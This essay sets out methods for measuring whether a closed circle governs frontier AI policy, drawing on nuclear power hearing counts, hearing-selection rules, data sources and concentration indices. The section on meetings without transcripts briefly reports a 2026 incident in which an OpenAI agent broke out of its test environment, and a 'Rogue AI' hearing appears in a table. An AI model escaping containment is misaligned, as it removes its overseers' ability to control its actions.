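# Measuring policy monopoly in AI through hearings, witnesses and venue counts

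## What a policy monopoly is and how it was first measured

A policy monopoly exists when a limited set of institutions and experts controls a public issue, and a favourable shared understanding of the issue protects that control. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists then at Texas A&M University, developed the idea around 1990 to explain why some American industries enjoyed friendly policy for decades and then lost it within a few years. As evidence, they counted magazine articles, congressional hearings and the committees that held them, and tracked these counts across much of the twentieth century.

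A policy subsystem is the set of officials, firms, experts and groups who regularly deal with one issue. *The Politics of Partisan Issue Attention* (Hughes 2015), a dissertation on Congress and offshore drilling, uses a common version of this definition, in which a subsystem consists of policy actors who interact on the basis of shared policy goals. A subsystem may be open or closed. Many subsystems include established opponents who sometimes win, and these subsystems are not monopolies. A policy image is the mix of facts and feelings through which people commonly understand an issue. A venue is an institution that has or claims authority to decide on the issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature.

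Baumgartner and Jones asked a question about older industries that also applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Do a few developers, specialists and officials form a closed circle around it, and does a favourable image keep others out? The available measures for answering this come from the older cases, above all civilian nuclear power.

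### How image and venue support each other

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones argued that economic interests become powerful by building institutions that support them, with help from officials who share their interests. Economic interests do this when the public is enthusiastic about a new technology or worried about a problem it might solve.

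Once such an institution exists, the image does much to protect it. If everybody agrees that a technology is good, the remaining decisions look technical (where to build, how fast, to what standard) and seem to belong to specialists. Legislators outside the circle have little to gain from spending time on these decisions, and they already face far more issues than they can follow. Because the specialists also supply most of the information from which outsiders form their view of the issue, their control of the venue sustains the image that keeps others out.

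A policy monopoly always has losers, but they keep losing inside its venue because the people who decide there accept the favourable image of the policy. Their better option is to find another institution with its own authority. To do that, they have to describe the issue differently, because jurisdiction depends on how an issue is described. A pesticide can accurately be described as an aid to farming before an agriculture committee and as a possible poison before a health committee. Baumgartner and Jones observed that every policy generates competing images like these, but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

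If the critics find their new audience, the feedback that protected the monopoly starts to work against it. A second committee holds a hearing, reporters cover it, the coverage makes the critical image more familiar, and a third committee or a state legislature sees a reason to step in. Baumgartner and Jones called this positive feedback, and they thought it could run for only short periods yet affect policy for decades. The effect lasts because the new agencies, new committee jurisdictions and other changes it leaves behind stay in place after the public loses interest. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, a later account of the theory, by then called punctuated equilibrium, emphasises institutions, arguing that the same system of organisations and rules produces both the many small adjustments and the occasional radical departure.

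Baumgartner and Jones used a narrower term, "subsystem collapse", for the breakdown of a policy monopoly. They defined it in their 1991 article "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems", in a passage reproduced on the web page *Subsystem collapse*. The term covers changes in the organisation of a subsystem that let interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" into the policy process in critical ways. Because the definition concerns access, a subsystem can collapse while the industry goes on making money. Baumgartner and Jones also allowed for degrees of collapse, so a sensible measure needs a scale rather than a yes or no.

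### The nuclear power monopoly

Few American industries have had a more closed set of institutions than civilian nuclear power in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a single committee with members from both houses of Congress. Power Magazine, a trade publication, contrasts this with how Congress usually divides its work. In today's House, for example, the Ways and Means Committee handles taxes, but other committees share authority over parts of tax policy, which limits its power. The Joint Committee had no such rivals under the 1946 law. In 1951 the Senate also largely ceded its power over atomic spending by seating three Joint Committee members on its appropriations committee for all atomic matters. The House made no such arrangement, so the monopoly was incomplete, and relations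 there between the Joint Committee and the appropriators stayed stormy.

The AEC was a promoter of nuclear power as much as a regulator. An official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, records that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to developing weapons and promoting commercial nuclear power, and the rest to regulation. An abstract in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) describes the Joint Committee and the AEC as living in symbiosis from 1947 until the mid-1970s. The committee worked largely by means other than legislation, and the two bodies made many basic decisions in private and announced them afterwards. One result was that Congress never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its main source of electricity, so a search of the statutes alone would have found little evidence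 of the monopoly.

An earlier volume of the agency's history, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) reprinted, lists other federal agencies, state governments, the nuclear industry and scientific organisations among the groups that shaped early regulation. This fairly large subsystem was still a monopoly because two closely allied bodies held authority and the public image of nuclear power discouraged anyone else from contesting that authority. Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans in 1955 were convinced that "atoms for peace" would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades and billions of dollars later they were just as convinced that nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious.

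### What Baumgartner and Jones counted

Their main source on public attention was the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index that lists articles in popular American magazines by subject. They measured attention by counting the entries on nuclear power each year. To measure tone, they read the titles and asked, roughly, whether an industry leader would be pleased or unhappy to see each one. This is crude, since a title can mislead about its article, but two coders can apply the rule quickly to thousands of entries going back to the start of the twentieth century.

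For Congress, they used the abstracts of the Congressional Information Service, a publisher that indexes hearings. They recorded each hearing's date, the committee or subcommittee that held it, and whether its subject was favourable to the industry or critical of it. The number of hearings per year measures Congress's attention. The number of different committees and subcommittees holding them measures how many venues inside Congress are active.

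Other sources in the 1991 proposal include the *New York Times*, stock indices, data on regulation, and the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory that can be used to count the organised groups in a field. Baumgartner and Jones also collected what they called "reality checks", data on how bad the underlying social or economic problem actually was. These checks matter because if child abuse or air pollution has simply become more common, a rise in attention to it is little evidence of who controls the policy.

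Volume and tone have to be kept separate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose magazines print 20 articles on an industry in one year, 16 of them favourable. A decade later they print 100 in a year, 30 of them favourable. The number of favourable articles has almost doubled, but their share has fallen from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. The share matters more for the theory because it is a proxy for the image of the industry that a legislator is likely to encounter when the issue comes up.

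The proposal described the analysis as a non-technical presentation of trends over time, meaning line charts that the reader compares by eye. Such charts make large reversals easy to see, but they are a weak basis for concluding that one line turned a year or two before another.

### The order of events

Nuclear power went through two waves of attention, of the general types that Baumgartner and Jones call a "wave of enthusiasm" and a "wave of criticism" and also illustrate with tobacco and pesticides. During the enthusiastic wave of the 1950s, magazines wrote often and favorably about atomic energy, while the hearings stayed with the Joint Committee. The monopoly grew stronger as attention rose. Assuming that a rise in coverage always means the same thing for a monopoly is therefore probably the easiest mistake to make with these data.

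The 1991 article and the 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, both trace the sequence of the critical wave. Magazine coverage became more negative in tone around the end of the 1960s. Congressional hearings then became more frequent and more critical during the 1970s, and committees other than the Joint Committee began to hold them. The formal institutions changed last, when Congress broke up the AEC, whose responsibility for safety ended in 1975, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The old arrangement had already ended by the time of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which many people remember as the turning point.

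The AEC's own hearings on reactor safety, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 1972, illustrate the middle of this sequence. Daniel Ford, a critic of the agency who was still in his twenties, testified there that August. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account from the period, stresses how unlikely a figure he was. He had studied economics at Harvard, was not a scientist, and had become a leader of the movement to make the country reconsider its rapidly growing commitment to nuclear electricity. Experts who hold a policy monopoly do not normally have to answer an economics graduate in public. A count of congressional hearings would miss the Bethesda hearings because an agency held them, so counts restricted to Congress can date the breach of a monopoly too late.

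Robert Cohen and Robert Lichter were much less sympathetic to the same change. In *Nuclear Power* (1983), they wrote that professionals had lost their decision-making freedom to activist groups, concerned citizens and, above all, the mass media. They also reported that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy. If Cohen and Lichter were right, the image of nuclear power worsened without a similar change in expert judgment. This is consistent with the theory, since an image includes feelings as well as facts. It also means that the breakup of a monopoly does not prove that the monopolists were wrong about the technology.

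The sequence rules out the simplest alternative to the claim that image and venue drove the change, which is that one accident caused all of it. It is less helpful for separating causes once the change is under way, because critical hearings produce critical articles, critical articles encourage hearings, and yearly totals make the two effects hard to tell apart.

If reactors became too expensive to build, or demand for electricity fell short, utilities might have stopped ordering them no matter which committees oversaw the industry. That would be a serious rival explanation for the industry's fate, but a weaker one for the spread of hearings across Congress, which is what the collapse of a subsystem means. A comparison with France gives the theory some support. Delmas and Heiman argue in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* that the backlash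 against nuclear power was widespread but affected the French and American programmes differently because their institutions differed. On that reading, a hostile image does most damage where critics have other venues to turn to.

### Which committees took over the issue

The nuclear case does not show whether the tone of congressional hearings changes because the old committee changes its mind or because new committees with different views take up the issue. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, addressed this question by following a series of issues through the hearing process over time. The histories they cite cover nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, drug control and civil aviation, among other subjects. Earlier researchers had mostly compared committees at a single point in time, to see, for example, whether farm-state members crowd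 onto the agriculture committee and bias it. Jones and his co-authors asked how firmly a committee controlled its issue and how that control changed.

They found that particular committees showed significant bias on an issue, so it mattered a great deal which committee held the hearing. They also found that new committees often claimed jurisdiction as people redefined the issue.

Together the two findings describe how Congress can reverse itself without any member changing position. In another invented example, committee A first holds all 10 hearings on an industry, and 2 of them (20 per cent) are critical. In the second period committee A does the same, but committees B and C also hold 15 hearings, of which 12 are critical. Across Congress 14 of the 25 hearings are now critical, or 56 per cent, and committee A's share of hearings has fallen from 100 per cent to 40. If committee A had held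 all 25 hearings and 14 had been critical, the overall tone would have been the same, but the committee would have kept its whole jurisdiction. Telling these two situations apart requires a breakdown by committee, so a record of tone without a record of venue is of limited use here.

Committees new to an issue tend to enter it through hearings that have no bill attached. Strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, but chairs have far more freedom to hold hearings without one. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, hypothesised that enterprising chairs use such hearings to claim new issues and to push a reluctant rival committee into action. If so, anyone who counts only hearings on bills will miss the early phase of a monopoly's breakup. But counting hearings without bills can overstate the breakup, because a committee that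 holds one wants the issue but may lack the power to decide it.

King (1994) examined the hearings of the House Commerce Committee from 1947 through 1990 and concluded that committees gain jurisdiction continuously and in small steps, through precedents about which committee handles which bills, rather than through the formal reforms of 1946, 1974 and 1980. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the theory that policy monopolies are destroyed suddenly, though the two can both be true of different issues or decades. Some growth in the number of active committees is therefore normal, and a break should stand out against it.

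Hughes also points out that measures built on hearings and passed laws capture only the attention of the majority party, which controls the committee agenda. So he studied more than 43,000 short floor speeches from the House of Representatives, and found that the majority shifted its attention when the minority did. A minority party can therefore attack an industry for some time before the committee record reflects it.

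### Pesticides as a contrast

The Department of Agriculture and the ordinary agriculture committees handled pesticides, with no equivalent of the Joint Committee, yet for a time this arrangement was about as hard to challenge. In 1957 department officials persuaded others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government began spraying from the air across virtually the whole South. The public then associated pesticides with an end to malaria, mosquitoes and houseflies, but two decades later, according to Baumgartner and Jones, people associated them with cancer and toxic waste.

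So a monopoly can exist without a special charter from Congress. It needs a venue that other institutions leave alone and an image that gives them a reason to stay out. Counting is harder without a charter, because researchers could identify the dominant committee for nuclear power in advance from the text of the law, but for pesticides they have to check who held the hearings.

### What each measure should do

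The cases suggest which way each measure should move. They also suggest splitting a monopoly's life into three periods, when it forms, holds and breaks, because some measures look alike in two of them.

| Measure | While the monopoly forms | While it holds | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of coverage | Rises | Low or falling | Rises sharply |
| Tone of coverage | Mostly favourable | Mostly favourable | Turns critical, probably early |
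| Number of hearings | May rise | Low and steady | Rises |
| Tone of hearings | Favourable | Favourable | Turns critical, mainly in newly active committees |
| Committees holding hearings | One or a few | The same one or few | More, and faster than the usual drift |
| Share held by the leading committee | High | High | Falls |
| Other venues (courts, states, agencies) | Few | Few, and they defer | Several, some of them hostile |

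Volume of coverage is the least informative row by itself, because it rises both when a monopoly forms and when it collapses. Tone distinguishes the two. The committee rows are harder to misread, but many committees may also be active on a new issue that nobody controls yet, where no monopoly ever existed. A real collapse requires an earlier period in which one venue clearly dominated. Tone and venue data are therefore most useful as changes from a baseline, and figures from a single year are rarely conclusive.

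A hearing's subject can also mislead someone coding its tone. The Joint Committee's published hearings covered the health impacts of nuclear energy and the management of nuclear waste, as well as budgets and international agreements, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. A coder who marked every hearing on waste as critical would wrongly conclude that the committee was attacking the monopoly it protected.

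### Cases with known endings

Baumgartner and Jones knew how some of their cases had turned out when they chose them. The opening pages of the proposal describe a book about how powerful interests "such as the nuclear, pesticides, and smoking industries, can be defeated", and by 1991 these industries' defeats were well known. The proposal covers eight issues in all (nine by a later count in Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2000), in *Studying Policy Dynamics*). They include urban affairs, as well as drug abuse and child abuse, where nobody legitimately defends the activity and the idea of a friendly monopoly hardly applies. But the expected signs in the table come mainly from the industries that lost.

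Because the three industries are all cases of collapse, they can show how often the pattern appears when a monopoly breaks, but not how often it appears when one survives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pattern appears in 90 per cent of collapses. If it also appears in 10 per cent of the monopolies that survive a bad patch, then seeing it favours collapse by nine to one. If it appears in 60 per cent of the survivors, it favours collapse by only 1.5 to one, which is hardly worth acting on. We cannot tell from the three industries which figure is closer. The absence of the pattern is therefore fairly good evidence that a monopoly still holds, provided there was one to begin with, while its presence is weaker evidence that the monopoly has gone.

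The cases are not independent of each other either. Robinson (2016), in *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, cites a remark in the 1991 article that subsystems in tobacco, pesticides, air and water pollution, trucking, telecommunications and nuclear power were destroyed or radically altered in the mid-1970s. He suspects a common factor in how people perceived risk and in their broader cultural outlook. The growth of the environmental and consumer movements in the 1960s and 1970s, to which Baumgartner and Jones gave a chapter, also suggests a common factor. If one broad shift disrupted all six subsystems, they are closer to one observation than to six, and the same sequence might not recur in a decade without such a shift.

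Part of the remedy is to compare these cases with issues that were not chosen for their drama. The Policy Agendas Project, the successor to this work, codes all congressional hearings since the 1940s by topic, so a researcher can check whether the number of committees involved in nuclear power grew faster than it did across Congress as a whole. A long enough record is harder to get. In a recorded talk about the 1993 book, Baumgartner said that he and Jones wanted to follow policies over perhaps 40 or 50 years to understand why some stayed stable for generations. If the nuclear series had ended in 1960, it would have shown a popular technology, a satisfied committee and no sign of trouble.

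## Choosing which hearings, forums and dockets count as frontier AI

The Policy Agendas Project gives nuclear energy its own topic code, 801, so researchers can quickly find congressional hearings on it. AI has no such code, so a researcher testing whether a closed group governs frontier AI must first decide which hearings belong to the issue. A careless choice can determine the answer in advance.

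### The unit and the period

The simplest unit is one hearing by one committee or subcommittee. The *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) follows a convention worth copying. A hearing that runs over several days takes one row, with its start date and number of days, and extra columns record a second committee or subcommittee that took part. Witnesses go in a separate table with one row per appearance.

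The witness table prevents inconsistent witness totals, which are an easy mistake to make. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Her methods section reports that 21 people testified, but her results describe industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants. Ten is 48 per cent of 21 and 63 per cent of 16, so industry had a majority only if the smaller total is correct.

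Forums and dockets need their own tables because a private forum with twenty guests and a docket with thousands of comments are too different from a four-witness hearing to add to the same total.

The period should start before the issue became prominent, so that later changes can be measured against a baseline. January 2021 is a reasonable choice because a new Congress began that month, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Official records can take up to two years to appear, so the most recent part of any series is provisional.

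### Why the Policy Agendas codes scatter AI

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues give each hearing "one and only one content code", so the counts for each topic add up to the total and a researcher can follow a topic back to 1946. This works less well for issues that cut across the categories.

Under the Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* (US edition, 2019), coders classify a hearing by its predominant policy area, regardless of the group or instrument involved. A hearing on mental health programmes for returning veterans, for example, goes under mental health. If two areas have equal weight, coders use the lower code number, a choice the guidelines describe as arbitrary. Most hearings that involve AI treat it as an instrument for use in hospitals, schools or armies, so they go under health, education or defence.

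The current master codebook, *CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 major topics and 220 subtopics, none of which is AI. The nearest is 1709, "Computers", which covers the computer industry, internet regulation and cyber security. AI hearings have also dealt with copyright (1522), export controls (1803), electricity (802) and job training (502), which have their own codes.

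Three hearings on 14 January 2026 show how AI hearings can be scattered across topic codes. FABBS's *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026) describes two of them. The House Education and Workforce Committee discussed students and workers, which suggests a code under education or labour. The House Science Committee examined the White House's AI Action Plan, which probably belongs under general technology policy (1700). The House Foreign Affairs Committee held the third, on an AI arms race with China, which a coder might well put under trade or foreign affairs. A researcher who downloaded everything under 1709 could miss all three but would get hearings on social media, cryptocurrency and network neutrality, which the 2019 edition lists as examples of that code.

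The Comparative Agendas Project could still add an AI code and apply it to old hearings. In 2019 it eliminated subtopic 336 and recoded every observation under it, according to its *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates*. Until it adds an AI code, its existing codes are useful as an extra column in a hand-built dataset and as a source of totals for all of Congress.

### From keyword search to reading

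A hand-built dataset starts with a search that is deliberately too wide. Older searches were often too narrow. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched the Congressional Record, which covers floor proceedings rather than committee hearings, for the exact phrases "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning". It counted each event once however often the phrase came up, which is sensible, but it left out the abbreviations. Leaving out "AI" would be a serious mistake in a search of hearing titles today, because many titles use only the abbreviation.

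Even a title search for "AI" can miss relevant hearings. R Street, a think tank, describes a House Science subcommittee hearing of 8 April 2025 whose title begins "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". A search needs the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to find that title. The search list should therefore include the names of developers and products, and terms such as "chatbot", "language model" and "foundation model".

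Frequency thresholds can then reduce the number of hearings. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) applies them to hearings on abortion and genetically modified organisms. The researchers kept hearings that used a seed term at least three times, used software to expand the keyword list, and then kept only hearings where the expanded keywords appeared a total of more than ten times. They then asked GPT-4 whether each hearing was primarily about the issue, based on the first 3,000 words spoken. This left 14 hearings on genetically modified organisms and 26 on abortion.

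A language model can do the same first sort for AI, but people should check the results. The first 3,000 words of a hearing are mostly opening statements, in which members can talk about any subject. Press articles that members submit for the published record can also distort keyword counts. POPVOX, a legislative information service, lists submissions from a House hearing on AI that include a report about an Apple chip engineer moving to a Chinese university. Counts should cover the spoken and written testimony but not these attachments.

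### A written inclusion rule

Two people then read each remaining hearing and assign it a level using the rule below, which is fixed in advance. Recording levels lets a later analyst change which hearings count as frontier AI without rebuilding the dataset.

1. Count an event if a public body invited outsiders to give information or opinions, or opened a docket for their comments. Leave out markups and business meetings, where members amend and vote on bills.
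2. Judge the subject from the official notice, the chair's opening statement and the testimony. For a docket, judge it from the agency's notice alone. Ignore the committee's name and the witnesses' employers.
3. Level 1: AI comes up at all.
4. Level 2: AI is the main subject. As a test, replace AI with another technology or another cause of the same problem. If most of the questions would still make sense, the hearing stays at Level 1.
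5. Level 3: the main subject is what the most capable general-purpose models of the time can do, or how their developers should build, test, secure, release or answer for them.
6. If the readers disagree after discussion, record the lower level, mark the case as borderline, and run every later calculation both ways.

The ban on using witnesses' employers to select hearings prevents a circular result. If a researcher includes hearings because OpenAI or Anthropic sent a witness, and then reports that developers appear at most frontier AI hearings, the selection rule has produced that finding. Researchers can still use developers' names as search terms to find candidates, but not to decide which ones to keep.

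### Six hearings under three boundaries

The table applies the rule to six real hearings. Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024), from the law firm's tracker, describes the one on government services. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026) reports on the most recent. The health and grid hearings come from *Hearings*, an online list of congressional meetings with AI in the title or the committee's name. The topic codes are an interpretation of the codebook, and the project has not published them.

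| Hearing | Committee | Likely topic code | AI mentioned | AI the main subject | Frontier models the main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | Senate Judiciary | Computers (1709) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI in government services, January 2024 | Senate Homeland Security | Bureaucracy (2002) or procurement (2007) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in health care, September 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Health (300s) | Yes | Yes | No |
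| AI chatbots, September 2025 | Senate Judiciary | Consumer safety (1525) or computers (1709) | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| AI and the Grid, April 2026 | House Energy and Commerce | Electricity (802) | Yes | No | No |
| Rogue AI, September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security | Homeland security (1615) or computers (1709) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grid hearing fails the replacement test despite its title. If aluminium smelters were driving up demand for power, the subcommittee could ask almost the same questions about supply and household bills.

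The chatbot hearing is harder to classify. It dealt with harm from a consumer product, which suggests Level 2. But Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal called for testing before deployment at the hearing, and that the chair, Josh Hawley, wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies. Both proposals would affect developers of general-purpose models, among others.

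If any mention of AI counts, each of the three committees holds two of the six hearings, or 33 per cent, and no committee dominates. If AI must be the main subject, two committees hold two of the five hearings each, or 40 per cent. Under the frontier boundary, Senate Judiciary and Senate Homeland Security have one hearing each, but counting the chatbot hearing gives Judiciary two of three, or 67 per cent. A researcher who used the frontier boundary and stopped at the end of 2024 would find one hearing in one committee, and could report complete control. These six hearings are illustrations rather than a sample, so the percentages can't be generalised to Congress, but they show how much one borderline decision can matter when the numbers are small.

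A wide boundary can also hide a monopoly. In an invented example, one committee holds 12 of the 15 hearings on frontier models, or 80 per cent. If the count also includes 60 hearings on AI in schools, farms and hospitals, three of them held by that committee, its share falls to 15 of 75, or 20 per cent. The issue now looks open, although the added hearings may not have weakened the committee's control over frontier models.

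Using only the narrow boundary could leave out critics who, like those of pesticides, redescribe the issue to reach another committee. Critics of AI may turn up at hearings on electricity bills or children's safety. The main analysis should therefore use Level 3, with Level 2 reported beside it, and an extra column should record whether anyone at a lower-level hearing proposed a duty or limit on model developers. If the spread of hearings appears only at Level 2 and that column is nearly empty, the additional committees are probably just covering their usual subjects.

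Leach chose six hearings from one subcommittee to trace shared ways of talking about AI. This very narrow selection suits that purpose, but it cannot show that one committee controls the issue. Eight of the 21 witnesses testified at sessions on journalism and on election deepfakes, which would probably reach only Level 2.

### Records and their gaps

No single source lists every hearing with its witnesses and transcript. Congress.gov, the official legislative site, is a natural starting point for schedules, but *Hearings* warns that the site's data feed omits some committee schedules. Those have to come from the committees' own websites.

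The main source for transcripts is GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office's site, which lets users search by witness, committee and date held. According to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, most hearings appear two months to two years after they take place, and some never appear, because each committee decides whether to publish. A study of 2025 and 2026 that relied on GovInfo alone would overrepresent the committees that publish quickly.

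Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, turned GovInfo's records into a research dataset of 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. They corrected misspelt and inconsistent committee names, which could otherwise make one committee count as two venues. They could identify the subcommittee for only 17,507 hearings, a little over half. They found no transcripts for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2021 and 2022, when it prioritised video over text, and only a few for 2023. That committee has since held hearings on chatbots, health care, biosecurity and the grid, so a series built on the dataset might make the committee appear to take up AI later than it did. *C-QUERI* (2025) covers 16,130 hearings and 69,149 witnesses, but it uses transcripts available by April 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is better for baselines than for frontier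 AI.

The Policy Agendas Project's hearings data also lag. According to the codebook, the latest two years may be incomplete, and the Comparative Agendas Project, the international network that hosts the data, advises users to note which version they have. Totals from the Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* make a poor denominator because they leave out subcommittee hearings, which outnumber full committee hearings in several House committees and account for every House hearing in the table above.

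Unofficial sources help with recent months. Tech Policy Press, a news site, often publishes transcripts within days. *Transcript* (Miller, 2024) appeared two days after the Joint Economic Committee hearing on AI that it records. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists 3,569 witnesses, mostly with their titles and employers. Law firms' trackers are good for finding hearings whose titles do not mention AI, but their dates need checking. Akin Gump's page, dated Monday 22 September 2025, places four AI hearings in that week but describes all four as past. *Hearings* dates two of them to 16 and 17 September, which is more likely to be right.

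### Meetings that leave no transcript

These sources miss some of the most relevant contact. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine closed AI Insight Forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate released no comprehensive public record of them. Hearing datasets would also miss meetings like the one Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. The article reported in July 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to see Senator Mark Warner, days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment.

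Formal hearings can be closed too. Jones and colleagues say transcripts stay unpublished for reasons including national security, individual privacy and the chair's discretion, and estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 hearings may be missing from the later decades of their data. Defence is among the topics most affected, so hearings on AI in cyber warfare or intelligence are more likely to be missing than hearings on AI in schools.

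Missing records of private meetings probably make policymaking look more open than it is, because people who already have access are the most likely to attend them. This bias is hard to estimate, and researchers should not invent data to correct it. They can list known closed events separately, with the date, host, reported participants and source, so that readers can at least compare the number of these events with the number of public hearings.

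A dataset limited to Congress also misses state and city hearings. On 5 October 2026, former AI researchers warned the New York City Council of catastrophic risks, and senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). This is clearly a Level 3 hearing. The dataset should include state and city hearings, with a column for the level of government so that analysts can include or exclude them.

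### Estimating what the search got wrong

The *Hearings* search includes some hearings that do not belong and misses others that do. A copy from May 2026 lists 40 meetings since March 2025. Judged by their titles, 25 are about AI, eight are markups or sessions on lists of bills, and seven match only because the committee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, including one on imported stone slabs and one on packing the Supreme Court. The search's precision, the share of hits that belong, is 25 out of 40, or 63 per cent.

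Recall, the share of relevant hearings that the search found, has to be checked against outside sources. Akin Gump's page lists four AI hearings from September 2025. *AI Updates* (2025), from K&L Gates, another law firm, adds four from that spring, and R Street's DeepSeek hearing brings the total to nine. *Hearings* includes two of the nine, a recall of 22 per cent. This is a harsh test because five of the nine date from the first weeks that the list covers, but even for September 2025 it includes only two of the four. The two missing September hearings were held by subcommittees with AI in their names, so the list's own rule should have included them. The likely cause is the incomplete data feed.

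Law firms choose what to report, so a random sample gives a better estimate of how many hearings the search missed. In an invented example, Congress held 2,000 hearings in the period and the search flagged 200. Two readers go through all 200 and keep 130 at Level 2 or above, a precision of 65 per cent. They then draw 300 at random from the 1,800 unflagged hearings and find two that belong. That rate, 0.67 per cent, implies about 12 missed hearings among the 1,800. The estimated total of relevant hearings is 142, and recall is 130 out of 142, or 92 per cent.

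That estimate rests on two hearings out of 300. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 2.4 per cent, which corresponds to between one and 43 missed hearings, so recall could be as low as 75 per cent.

The readers can narrow the range by sampling only unflagged hearings whose transcripts mention AI at least once, since a hearing cannot have AI as its main subject without mentioning it. Suppose there are 300 of these, and the readers sample 100 and find four that belong. That again implies 12 missed hearings, but the interval now runs from about three to 30, and the lowest plausible recall rises to 81 per cent, with a third of the reading. Hearings without transcripts need a separate check against notices or video.

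The readers should also note which committees held the missed hearings. If the leading committee held 78 of the 130 hearings found, its share is 60 per cent. If other committees held all 12 missed hearings, that share falls to 55 per cent, and if they held 30 missed hearings, it falls to 49 per cent.

Researchers can also check a new dataset against an independent count. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 AI hearings in 2023. A new dataset with only ten hearings at Level 2 for that year, or as many as a hundred, would need an explanation.

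## Counting venues and measuring how attention is spread among them

The easiest measure from a list of AI hearings is the number of committees that held at least one. Baumgartner and Jones tracked this count as hearings on nuclear power spread beyond a single joint committee. Anyone can check it, but it weights all committees equally, however many hearings they held. If one committee held 36 hearings and four others held one each, the count would be five, the same as for five equally active committees.

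### The Herfindahl index and the effective number

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated a market is, and it works equally well for committees. The researcher divides each committee's hearings by the total to get its share, squares the shares and adds them up:

index = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Here p is a committee's share and k is the number of active committees.

Suppose four committees hold 40 AI hearings, split 20, 10, 5 and 5. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and 0.0156, which add up to an index of 0.34. Greene and Bevan (2013), in *How Many Parties?*, explain the index as the probability that two items picked at random are of the same type. Here, two hearings picked at random have a 34 per cent chance of belonging to the same committee. The index would be 1 if one committee held every hearing and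 0.25 if all four held the same number.

Dividing one by the index gives the effective number, which is easier to interpret. One divided by 0.34 is 2.9, so hearings are about as concentrated in these four committees as they would be in three equally active ones. When one committee holds 36 hearings and four others hold one each, the effective number is 1.2.

A year with few hearings tends to look more concentrated than it was, which matters for AI because the early years have so few. If the true index is h, a random sample of n hearings gives on average h + (1 − h)/n. Suppose h stays at 0.15. A year with six hearings would then average 0.29 and a year with 60 would average 0.16. The corresponding effective numbers are 3.4 and 6.1, so the issue would appear to open up even though only the number of hearings had changed. The researcher can remove most of this bias by calculating the chance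 that two different hearings come from the same committee. For the 40 invented hearings this is (20×19 + 10×9 + 5×4 + 5×4) / (40×39), or 0.33, and the effective number becomes 3.1.

### Shannon entropy and the committees at the margin

Greene and Bevan object to the Herfindahl index because squaring gives small categories almost no weight, which can bias a study towards finding stability. A share of 0.02 contributes only 0.0004 to the index. When a monopoly starts to break, the newcomers are likely to be committees with a single hearing each.

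Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, gives them more weight. The researcher multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

For the split of 20, 10, 5 and 5, the entropy is 1.21. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives a second effective number, 3.4. If four more committees hold one hearing each, the simple count doubles from four to eight. The Herfindahl effective number rises by 20 per cent, from 2.9 to 3.5, and the entropy version rises by 38 per cent, from 3.4 to 4.6.

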